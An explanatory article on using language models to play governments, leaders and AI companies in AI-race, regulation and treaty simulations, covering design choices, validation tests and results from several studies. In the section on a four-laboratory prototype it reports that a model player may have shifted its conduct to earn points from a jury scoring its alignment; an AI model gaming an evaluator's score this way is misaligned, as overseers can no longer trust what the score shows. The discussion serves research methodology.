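# Language Models Playing Governments and Leaders in AI Race and Treaty Scenarios

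## How a language model is made to play a government

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A simulated government is a language model instructed to answer or act as a state, its leadership or one of its leaders, such as the head of state or foreign minister. Researchers and policy analysts have begun to use them in simulated crises and negotiations. Planners are interested in them for questions such as what China would do if the United States proposed a verified limit on the development of advanced AI.

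Before language models existed, planners worked on such questions using methods such as the tabletop exercise, a structured role-play in which people act as governments, firms or other actors in a scenario. These exercises depend on good players. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that the best players are often overbooked and that flying them in for a game of one to three days is expensive.

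Another way is to solve a formal model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats a pause in frontier AI as a game between a leading country and a follower, with voluntary entry, costly monitoring and the chance of a secret advance. Cooperation can hold in that game as long as each country's gain from the pause at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. Anyone can inspect the logic, but the analyst has to supply the gains, and what Beijing thinks it would gain is a large part of what the planner wanted to find out. With a language model, the analyst can instead describe the situation in ordinary prose and get an answer in prose, as many times as needed, without supplying those numbers.

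### A draft agreement as the running example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a concrete example of a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its main limit is on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,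 has to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The parties also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or would defeat verification. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. States that stay outside the agreement lose access to AI chips.

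Scher and colleagues do not expect either government to sign today. They write that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development, though they believe that leaders who understood the danger would act. They also concede that the agreement gives up the American lead in AI and that verification could leak sensitive information. A forecast of Beijing's reply therefore depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is. In a simulation, the designer either writes that belief into the instructions or leaves it to the model.

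### Why a model can write like a ministry

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how each document in a body of text, its training corpus, continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches a model to write as many different people. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires something like a model of Obama, and continuing a quarrel on a web forum requires a model of the people in it. The paper compares the result to an author who can voice many characters. On this view, a foreign ministry is another such character, and probably an easy one, because ministries publish a great deal in a consistent style with recurring phrases, and journalists and scholars quote them at length.

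In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers and discouraging harmful ones. Marks and colleagues argue that the model still works like an author writing characters after this stage, and that post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users' requests. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a planner who types "You are the government of China" gets China as played by the Assistant, whose politeness and caution can show through.

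The training corpus also probably contains little of what governments say in private, which a planner would most want it to include. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) makes this point about nuclear crises, but it also applies to AI diplomacy. States publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat, while officials probe the limits of those threats behind closed doors. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible but unproven explanation of model behaviour. In AI treaty scenarios the distortion could instead favour cooperation, because governments praise international cooperation on AI in public but settle what they would give up for it in meetings that leave no public transcript.

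### A state, a leader or a bureaucracy

The word "China" in a prompt can stand for quite different things, and a model will answer as any of them. The simplest is the state as a single actor with a set of interests. This is close to how game theorists write, and the public record covers it directly, since treaties, votes and export bans are acts of states. This view leaves out all disagreement inside the government.

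A leader is a more specific role than a government. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes wargame software from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the CIA. For some geopolitical games, the team modelled characters on historical foreign leaders, using public information from sites such as Wikipedia about their political leanings, leadership style and decision-making habits. Press reports have described similar chatbots of foreign leaders. Such a persona makes most sense where one person makes the decisions. Even then, a leader's choice depends on what advisers tell them, and in a simulation the person who writes the prompt takes the place of all the advisers.

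*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), which sets out the original design of Snow Globe, represents a bureaucracy as a "team". The program collects a response from each member and has a designated leader merge them into one. A Chinese team for the draft agreement might include diplomats who like the seat on a two-member council, officers who want some chips kept off the register, an industry ministry that has to do the registering, and companies that would have to stop training. The designer has to decide who takes part and who makes the final decision, though outsiders rarely know either about a real government.

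The right way to have a model play a government depends on what the planner wants to predict. Imitating a ministry's spokesman may be enough to guess how Beijing would respond on the day Washington announces the proposal. But even an excellent imitation would not help predict whether China then declares every computing cluster within 120 days, because that depends on thousands of people in agencies and firms.

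### The parts of a simulation

Suppose the planner settles on China's leadership as a single actor. The planner first writes the persona prompt, which tells the model whom to play and with what aims, limits and knowledge. The prompt can be a single sentence. In a demonstration game by Hogan and Brennen, two invented countries dispute a province, and the leader of each comes in two versions. The dove's goal is to avoid war no matter what, and the hawk's is to preserve sovereignty or unify the nation, even if that means starting a war. For the draft agreement, the sentence would rank catching up with American AI against avoiding a catastrophe, and that ranking would largely determine the result. If the prompt omits the ranking, the model uses whichever one its training makes most likely, so the simulation still isn't neutral.

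The briefing describes the situation. In the military simulation from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), each model that plays a nation receives a briefing every simulated day that covers the scenario, the nations, recent actions and their effect on resources. The planner's briefing would contain the draft agreement, and its writer would have to decide how to present the preamble's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. The briefing could describe this as established fact, as the American view, or as a claim that China's own scientists dispute. Each version would be a different experiment, and the choice between them may matter more than any article of the treaty.

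The model can act by choosing from an action menu, which is a fixed list of moves, or by writing whatever it would do in free text. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used menus to compare models with students who had played the same exercises. Each player made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, from three to six options that instructors had graded by severity. Menus make moves easy to count, but they also limit what can happen. If the options for a draft agreement are "accept, reject, propose amendments", a simulated China cannot sign and keep a hidden data centre. Free text removes that limit, but someone then has to decide whether "China welcomes the initiative and calls for further study" counts as a no. Any menu should include doing nothing, because delay or silence is a common response to a diplomatic proposal. An essay in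 the defence journal War on the Rocks warns that games give human players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action.

Turns determine who moves when and how much time passes. In three of the four exercises that Solopova and colleagues used, the student groups chose, heard and discussed the results, and chose again. In Hogan and Brennen's game, both leaders state their plans without seeing the other's, except that Washington speaks first on a treaty proposal. Each move covers a year. With turns that long, the 120-day deadline for declaring chips passes within a single move, so the simulation cannot show a government hesitating over it.

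In the usual set-up, a model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the program sends the earlier text back. Hogan and Brennen keep a "history", an ordered list of past events, and put it into each new prompt. Players can share one history or have separate, incomplete ones, which is how a game represents secrets. For example, a data centre that China is hiding must appear in China's history but not in America's. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses a separate "world model" to summarise the earlier turns under rules on tone, length and content. If the summary omits a concession, that concession no longer affects the negotiation.

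The adjudicator is the person, program or model that decides what the players' moves lead to. Adjudication used to be the slow part of a wargame, and War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, describes seminars there that tried using language models to speed it up. Hogan and Brennen give the job to a model with the request "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". A further instruction, "Include unexpected consequences", adds events that no player ordered. They list two common faults, repetition from move to move and plans that no player proposed. If the simulated China signs the draft agreement and cheats, the adjudicator determines whether inspectors find out. That decision rests on a guess about how well verification works, which Gan makes an explicit variable, but in the results it looks like a fact about China.

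Designers can leave most of this to the model or fix most of it in rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats that division as a central question for any simulation with language models. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 unclassified studies, classifies AI wargames partly by how much creative freedom players and adjudicators have. Researchers also divide the work in various ways when they run AI-race games with models.

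The large number of reasonable settings is a problem. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025), a psychologist's study of simulated survey respondents, lists the choices behind even a short questionnaire: which model to use, how much randomness to allow, how much background to give on each person, whether to ask the questions together or one at a time, and whether to rescale the answers afterwards. Four such choices, with a handful of settings each, gave Cummins 252 versions of one small survey. He argues that without good grounds for preferring some settings, researchers could get almost any result they liked. Simulating a government involves more choices than simulating answers to a questionnaire, and the people who build the simulation often care about the result.

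### What a thousand runs measure

A language model's output is normally somewhat random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Hogan and Brennen use this randomness to see a range of outcomes, because no simulation includes every small detail that can decide a real crisis. They run the game twenty times for each pairing of hawks and doves. Repeated runs are a sound way to learn how the output changes when one sentence of the prompt changes.

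Problems arise when the planner treats the count as a forecast. If the planner runs the draft agreement 1,000 times and the simulated China rejects it in 600, the usual 95% interval for the share of rejections is 57% to 63%, calculated as the share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ runs). With 100 runs and the same share, the interval would be 50% to 70%, so ten times as many runs cut the margin to about a third. But the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how often this model, with this prompt, writes a rejection.

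Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate how adding simulated answers can make a wrong estimate look more certain. In their example, the true share of people who would answer yes is 0.4, but the model's average is 0.6. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about eighteen on, it has narrowed around 0.6 and no longer contains the true value. They propose calibrating the number of simulated answers on similar questions that people have already answered. They find how many the model can supply before its intervals exclude the true value too often, and use no more than that. A school can do this to predict results on a new test question because it has results from old ones, but a planner studying the first treaty of its kind has no comparable human answers.

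A survey estimates a share of a population, but a simulation of Beijing tries to predict a single decision. If China refuses in 60% of runs, that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance of refusal, unless someone has shown that such frequencies matched the outcomes of comparable past cases. The spread between runs doesn't measure real uncertainty about Beijing either. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that models tend to collapse toward their most probable responses. A thousand runs can therefore agree for reasons that have nothing to do with China. Panda and Reddie hold that models playing wargames yield data only on models, not on the people who would make the decisions. That goes too far if a simulation has a good record of matching real conduct, but it is up to whoever wants to use the simulation to produce that record.

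### Four tests of credibility

The record can take several forms, and some are much harder tests than others. The easiest and most popular test is whether the answer sounds right to experts. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models relied mainly on believability. An expert will notice if a simulated China ignores Taiwan. But pre-training teaches a model to write fluently and in character, and the expert and the model have largely read the same documents, so their agreement is weak evidence about a decision that neither has seen.

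A harder test compares the model with human players who get the same briefing and the same choice of moves. Solopova and colleagues measure how often the model and students chose the identical action, and how severe the chosen actions were. These measurements are better than an impression, but their meaning depends on who the human players are. If students at American universities play China, a model that matches them plays China the way those students do. Former officials would be a better comparison, though they too would be guessing how China would act.

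The third test compares the model with what governments did, rather than with stand-ins. Snow Globe's developers have connected it to a collection of 496 historical crises that could be used for this. But the model's training data may already contain the outcomes, so a correct answer could be recall. A fair test needs events later than the training data, or some other guard against recall, which leaves far fewer cases, and none of them will be a treaty on superintelligence.

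Even a good score there would not tell planners, who choose the terms, whether a different council, a higher threshold or fewer inspectors would change the reply. The hardest test is therefore whether the answer changes correctly when the proposal changes. A simulated China that met every proposal with support in principle and objections in detail might match the diplomatic record rather well and still be worthless for drafting. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* argues more generally that a believable agent does not justify using a simulation to explore unknown scenarios, because the process behind the answers must be plausible too. It also warns against validating a single agent and then trusting the whole simulation, including the adjudicator.

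An existing treaty draft can be used to test this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to the draft by Scher and colleagues, but its council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so China has one vote in fifteen instead of a veto. The drafts also differ on how mid-sized training runs are approved. In the website's version, 30 days without a response from the agency counts as consent, while the other draft requires signatures from both countries' inspectors. If a simulation gives the same reply to both drafts, it probably doesn't account for a difference that Chinese negotiators would notice at once.

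It is less clear which way the reply should move. A veto protects Beijing, but Chinese diplomats have long preferred UN-style bodies to small clubs, so specialists could argue that either draft is more acceptable. Some other changes have more predictable effects. Removing American inspectors from Chinese data centres, with everything else equal, should not make a refusal more likely, and reordering the articles should not change the reply. A simulation that fails these tests can be rejected without further examination. For one that passes, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a two-stage protocol from the research literature, in which the simulation first reproduces established findings and only then makes new predictions. For the draft agreement, the established findings would have to come from nuclear arms control, chemical weapons or chip export controls, and nobody can yet check whether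 success there carries over to AI.

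## Simulations of AI races and AI regulation run with language models

Researchers have already used language models to simulate the kind of competition that a treaty on advanced AI would try to stop. The models mostly play companies, sometimes with a regulator and the public. Governments seldom appear, and hardly ever as negotiators. These studies are still relevant to the planner's problem, because a government weighing a pause faces much the same choice as a company in an AI race, where rivals compete to build more capable AI first at some cost to safety. Both must decide whether to accept a slower pace when a rival might not.

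### A race between two companies

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play a simple version of this choice. Two companies play a number of rounds. In each round both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and each learns the other's choice only afterwards. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Each round also pays the company a small amount:

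| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe pays more in both columns and is also faster, so a company that thought only about the current round would always choose it.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with a probability of 20%, which makes nine rounds the average, and neither company knows which round will be the last. The company that has moved furthest wins a prize of 100, and two companies that are level split it. A winner, or a company that shares the prize, can still suffer a setback, with this probability:

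setback probability = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The experimenters fix the maximum risk at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for the whole race. A setback wipes out all the company's earnings, including the prize. A company that finishes behind faces no such risk and keeps its earnings from the rounds, however recklessly it played.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also always plays Safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, for a total of 59 with no risk. If it plays Unsafe just once, it earns 10.4 from the rounds, finishes with 9.5 steps to the rival's 9, and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. The highest maximum risk is 0.9, so its chance of a setback is at most 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%, and its expected total is at least about 99. A company that plays Unsafe in every round earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, but its chance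 of losing everything equals the maximum risk.

| Company's choices over nine rounds | Expected earnings, maximum risk 0.1 | Maximum risk 0.6 | Maximum risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A high maximum risk therefore deters constant recklessness but does little to deter a single breach. The breach also badly hurts the rival who stayed Safe, who ends with 8.6 instead of 59. If both companies play Unsafe once, they tie again, and at the highest risk each can expect 54, less than if neither had done so. In the treaty case, the single Unsafe round corresponds to one undeclared training run. The game makes the treaty look more robust than it would be, because the rival sees every move after the round and can respond, while a government that hides a data centre may never face a response.

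The rules also assume that the setback can strike only the winner, so a company can escape it by losing. Scher and colleagues proposed their draft agreement because they fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that came second. A government that shared this fear would be playing a different game, in which a rival's breach threatens its survival as well as its market share. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out collective harm, along with regulation, communication and uncertainty about what AI can do.

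In races with more than two companies, the payments depend on how many companies play Safe and how many play Unsafe. Let D be the number of Safe companies plus 1.5 times the number of Unsafe ones. In each round, a Safe company earns 4/D − 1 and an Unsafe company earns 6/D. With two companies, these formulas give the payments in the first table. With three companies that all play Safe, each earns 0.33. If one of them switches to Unsafe, it earns 1.71 and the other two earn 0.14 each.

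### Whether the model can follow the race

A model can return a correctly formatted "Safe" or "Unsafe" without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension before interpreting behaviour. They wrote 41 short questions about the rules, the current position, the result of a move and the expected earnings, varied the wording, and collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

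Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up the payment for a single round without error. It did far worse when it had to keep track of a changing race, working out the current state correctly in 37.0% of cases, updating it correctly after a move in 22.2%, and calculating expected earnings correctly in 16.7%. Including the verified result of the calculation in the question raised overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%. A player that cannot do the calculations in the worked example is probably not using them to choose between Safe and Unsafe, even if its choices look sensible.

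How the researchers described the game also affected play. They presented the same game to Qwen through eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Qwen never chose Unsafe in the technology story, at any level of risk, but chose it up to about a third of the time in other stories. The story changed Qwen's play in six comparisons when P stood for Safe and in none when Q did. Pham and colleagues warn against reading much into the letters, because they did not fully separate the effect of the code from that of the repetition, and Qwen had failed the comprehension questions for this version too. Still, planners should be uneasy about relying on a simulated government if its answer might depend on which letter stands for "accept".

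The researchers compared Qwen with an evolutionary model, in which players in a population tend to adopt strategies that do well. The evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play in 99.2% of choices at the lowest risk, 98.0% at the middle risk and 1.9% at the highest. Qwen showed no such drop, which means that the payoffs alone did not determine its choices. The difference isn't a mistake by Qwen, since a single prompted model is not a population under selection.

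An important gap in the audit is that it covered only Qwen, a small model that was already old in 2026, while the comparison with people used seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Those larger models may track the race much better, but Pham and colleagues have not shown this. By their own standard, they should have checked this first for the seven models.

### Seven models and 340 people

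The human data came from an earlier experiment by two team members, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, in which people played the two-company race. Pham and colleagues compared the complete records of 340 participants with 60 players from each of the seven models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

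GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people on these averages, but its choices depended much less on what its opponent had just done. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's next move, carrying 48% of the weight in a statistical model of their choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A planner who wants to know how Beijing would respond to an American breach needs a simulation that gets the reaction right, and matching people's averages is almost no evidence of that. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in how much weight the opponent's last move carried, at 51%, although it played Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

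The models also varied much less than the people. A program sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Every Claude Opus 5 player and 93% of the Claude Sonnet 5 players fell into two patterns, both of which began with both sides playing Safe. Three patterns covered 95% of the GPT-5-nano players. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so 1,000 runs would have given nearly unanimous answers at those two levels. At each level of risk, the people ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe.

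The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 72% at the middle one and 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% throughout. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose Unsafe 70% of the time when the maximum risk was 0.9, and a winner that played this way would lose everything in about 63% of races. These figures come from only ten races per model at each level of risk, but the gaps between models are too wide to ignore. A planner who chose a model to play a government would also be choosing how that government responds to risk.

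Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The researchers do not attribute these changes to the number of rivals, because adding a company also changes the payments and lengthens the prompt. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. The human experiment had a similar result. If governments behaved the same way, China might be harder to restrain than the United States while China trails in AI. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks. Pham and colleagues suspect that the game itself caused the reversal, since a company that often plays Unsafe moves faster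 and so tends to be in the lead.

### One description in the prompt

Those descriptions of executives were the strongest influence in the study. The researchers wrote six versions, from very cautious to very fond of risk, adapted from a standard set of gambles that economists use to measure risk preference. Between the most cautious version and the boldest, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, the smallest increase among the seven models tested this way. For GPT-5.6 Terra it rose by 98.3 points, from almost none of its moves to almost all of them.

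Before playing, the people had taken a similar gamble test with real money at stake. Their scores were almost uncorrelated with how often they chose Unsafe (−0.015), and people at every score chose it between 49% and 62% of the time on average. Their general taste for risk hardly mattered compared with what happened in the race, whereas a few words about risk determined nearly all of the models' behavior. Pham and colleagues treat such a persona as an instruction about how to play and warn that it is not evidence of a lasting preference inside the model.

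This is a serious problem for simulated governments, because analysts describe governments in these terms. A briefing might call Beijing "cautious" or "willing to accept risk to close the gap", and specialists could defend either phrase. The hawks and doves in Hogan and Brennen's game are personas of the same kind. The planner can at least measure the problem by testing the draft agreement under several defensible descriptions and seeing how much the answer changes. If it changes from acceptance to refusal, the result depends on the description, and the planner has learned little about Beijing.

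### Developers, regulators and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a developer, a user and a regulator, the role closest to a government. One language model plays all three, either GPT-4o from OpenAI or Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. Newer models have since replaced both. The developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, the regulator whether to enforce them, and the user whether to trust and adopt an AI system. The players choose without communicating.

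The developer has reason to comply only when it expects enforcement, but the regulator does better not to enforce when the developer complies. This problem is familiar from real regulation. If the user adopts the system, the developer earns 4. It pays 0.5 to comply, or a penalty of 1.5 if it cheats and the regulator enforces the rules. It therefore ends up with 3.5 for complying, 2.5 for cheating under a strict regulator and 4 for cheating under a lenient one. The regulator also earns 4 from adoption, but enforcement costs it 0.5 in one version and 5 in another. If it catches the developer cheating, it pays a further 0.5 to punish it and receives a bonus, so enforcing against a cheating developer is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 1 in the first version or 5.5 in the second. An inspectorate under an AI treaty could face the same problem, because its budget would look most wasteful in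 years when nobody cheated.

Users earn 4 from a safe system and nothing if they refuse to use it. In one version of the game, an unsafe system still earns them 0.8, so they do better by trusting, whatever the developers and regulators do. Evolutionary game theory mostly predicts that users will then trust, developers will cheat and regulators will not enforce the rules. But when GPT-4o played a single round with expensive enforcement, its users tended to refuse, although this could only lower their payoff. Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that the model's choices reflected both the payoffs and what it had learned about the real world, where many people distrust AI.

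If they are right, the model used knowledge that was not in the payments, as a planner would hope. But the result doesn't show whether the users' refusal reflects real public distrust, generally gloomy news coverage or confusion about the rules. The same doubt would apply if a simulated China turned down a treaty that was in its interest according to its briefing.

Buscemi and colleagues also tried a rule under which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. In single-round games, the rule led to more trust, compliance and enforcement with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large, all three players tended to cooperate without the rule, but when it was added, the usual outcome was that users refused, developers cheated and regulators did nothing. An official using these simulations to judge whether publishing regulators' records would build trust would reach opposite conclusions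 depending on the model, even though both models had the same payoffs and instructions.

The results changed again when the game lasted ten rounds. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first and then gradually stopped, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped early and later recovered. Longer play also brought GPT-4o closer to the predictions of game theory, perhaps because the results of earlier rounds gradually influenced its choices more than its initial tendencies did.

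Finally, the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict regulator that demands verification before release or a lenient one that lets developers regulate themselves. The two models then agreed more, usually on distrust, cheating and leniency. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that fixing personalities could make results easier to reproduce. That is true, but fixing personalities doesn't make the results more accurate. Without personalities, GPT-4o had leaned towards trust in the same game, so the agreement came from the added description.

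### Four laboratories and two governments made of numbers

An open-source prototype released in May 2026 puts the United States and China into an AI race, though neither country makes any decisions. The players are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by one of its own models. Each turn covers a year, in which a player can take up to two actions from a menu of seven, such as buying computing power, raising capital, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. The players can also send one another short messages. The designers borrowed loosely from a simulation of nuclear crises by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne.

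The simulation represents each of the two governments by its stocks of computing power, capital and influence, and by four scores from 0 to 100 for how far ahead it looks, how much transparency it expects, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. The designers got the starting scores by asking a language model and then adjusted some by hand. At the end of each year, a jury of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) reads what happened and moves each score by at most five points. China can therefore become slightly more tolerant of risk, but it cannot propose, refuse or break an agreement. The available actions do not include a treaty either, though the designers list international agreements with verifiable compliance among the actions they would like to add.

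The designers have run the simulation a few dozen times, for three turns each, and have not yet analysed the results statistically. The companies tended towards openness in runs with a breakthrough in making AI safe, and tended to gather resources when governments took control of computing power. The designers acknowledge that these are impressions from short games.

The DeepSeek model consistently moved its company towards more transparency and more democratic values, contrary to the profile that the designers had given it. The designers aren't sure why, but they suggest that the design may encourage such behaviour, or that China could gain if the United States slowed down to work on safety. The scoring is an obvious possible cause. Part of each player's score comes from a jury's view of how well aligned its conduct was, so a player can earn points by acting in ways that the jury likes.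 All three jurors come from American companies that also have a player in the game, and DeepSeek is the only player with no juror from its own company. Another possibility is role drift, a model's gradual return from its assigned character to its default manner and values, which researchers have studied separately in long conversations.

Running the same game without the jury's score, or with a Chinese model on the jury, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, the episode is a reason to be wary of any simulated Chinese actor that becomes more open as the game goes on, because a planner could easily mistake that change for a sign that Beijing would eventually accept inspections.

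Having each company's own model play that company does not necessarily make a simulation more realistic. The company trained the model, but the model has no access to management's discussions, and the company did not design its assistant character to imitate its executives. The same objection applies to using a Chinese model to play China.

### Governments that act for themselves

The closest thing to simulated governments bargaining over AI is *DeAI simulation*, a hackathon project on the site of the contest organiser ETHGlobal. In its scenario, a small laboratory in Dubai has built Aurora-9, a model that passes the threshold of artificial general intelligence. Aurora-9 has attacked the American power grid, Chinese water systems and European railways, and has published a list of things it will not do to any government that leaves it alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the governments of the United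 States, China and the European Union, and Claude Opus 4.7 plays Aurora-9. The four players take turns, each acting on the messages it has received, and the game stops after fifty turns.

The developer reports that the four players usually finish with different accounts of what happened and who came out ahead. That is plausible for a real crisis, but it is also what one would expect from four prompts that each describe a different side. The page includes no transcripts, counts or comparison with people. Its most useful detail is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play Aurora-9 about half the time once the conversation turned hostile, so the developer gave that part to Claude Opus 4.7. The developer does not say whether the governments ever tried to reach an agreement. In any case, the scenario would call for an emergency response, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have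 governments act before anything has gone wrong.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which language models play named governments negotiating a treaty on AI. Unpublished exercises could exist, such as a classroom simulation or a model United Nations with language models as delegates. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records on AI published from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI on the conduct of foreign policy. Five deal with real-world matters, including wargames, escalation and territorial disputes, and the other seven use stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy. None of the 12 concerns an AI agreement. Pozniak and Sania note that governments or their suppliers may have classified work that outsiders cannot count.

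Several other studies contain part of what such a simulation would need. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tells a model that it represents a nation in continuing diplomatic relations with another and lets the two exchange a short message before each choice. The nations are unnamed, and the goal is to collect points. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses model players to test theories of international relations, but explicitly does not claim that their behaviour mirrors that of states. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), assemblies of six or seven agents draft fundamental rights and red lines for an imaginary nation of AI systems. The agents produce legal text, as a treaty simulation would require, but they represent no existing country.

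Simulated trade negotiations come closest to the form of a treaty. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), models play six countries that bargain in ordinary language over tariffs and shares of trade. A program then checks whether the signed terms are possible and calculates how much each country can deliver. A model with ordinary prompting reached agreement 75% of the time but ended with an economic score of 57.1 out of 100, while an agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8. Countries could sign terms that were invalid, or valid terms that brought them little. A simulation of the draft AI agreement that ended at signing would likewise not show whether countries could carry out its terms, which require chips to reach monitored facilities within 120 days. One *TradeWar* scenario cuts off a high-technology export, but Kong and colleagues stress that the country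 names are only labels and that the game is not meant to forecast policy.

Two other exercises deal with AI incidents rather than treaties. One of Hogan and Brennen's demonstration games is a tabletop exercise on responding to an AI incident, which language models can play from start to finish. *Rehearsing the future* describes a free exercise on election misinformation in which AI runs the simulation for one human player.

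People, rather than language models, have mostly done the analysis of how China would handle an AI treaty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an entry in a policy contest run by the research group Apart Research, examines a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It concludes that the plan would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party political system works. Researchers could give a language model the same plan, have it play the ministries, provinces and companies that the author has in mind, and compare its answer with the essay.

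Such a simulation would not be hard to build. The hackathon project needed only a few hundred lines of new code on top of existing software. Checking the simulation is harder because, as Pozniak and Sania point out, the best test material would be records of real diplomatic exchanges, which are the data states are least willing to release.

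## Models and human players in the same international crises

Because researchers do not have access to records of real diplomacy, they have compared models with human players in the same crises. Three such comparisons used a set of classroom exercises, a game with 214 national security specialists, and a single wargame at George Mason University. They covered military, trade and disaster crises, and none involved a treaty on AI.

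### Counting matches and allowing for luck

Solopova and colleagues scored six models against groups of students at American universities by exact agreement, the share of decisions in which a model picked the same option as the students. The opening American turn in the exercise on the United States, China and Taiwan shows how the count works:

| Decision | Students | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-Plus | Options on the menu |
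|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Sanction Chinese Communist Party members | Cut chip technology exports to China by 10% | Press allies to limit trade with China | 5 |
| Security | Sail warships through the Taiwan Strait | Sail warships through the Taiwan Strait | Hold exercises with Asian allies | 6 |
| Diplomatic | Propose a summit | Phone Chinese officials | Propose a summit | 5 |

Gemini and Qwen each match the students in one of three decisions, so both score 0.33, although the two models never make the same choice. The score gives no credit for near misses. Qwen's choice counts as a complete miss even though the instructors gave the allied exercises and the passage through the strait the same severity grade.

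Some matches are luck. A player who picked at random from these menus would match the students with a probability of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/5, or 19% on average. A common correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The corrected score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. With chance agreement at 19%, an observed score of 0.54 becomes 0.43, and 0.33 becomes 0.18.

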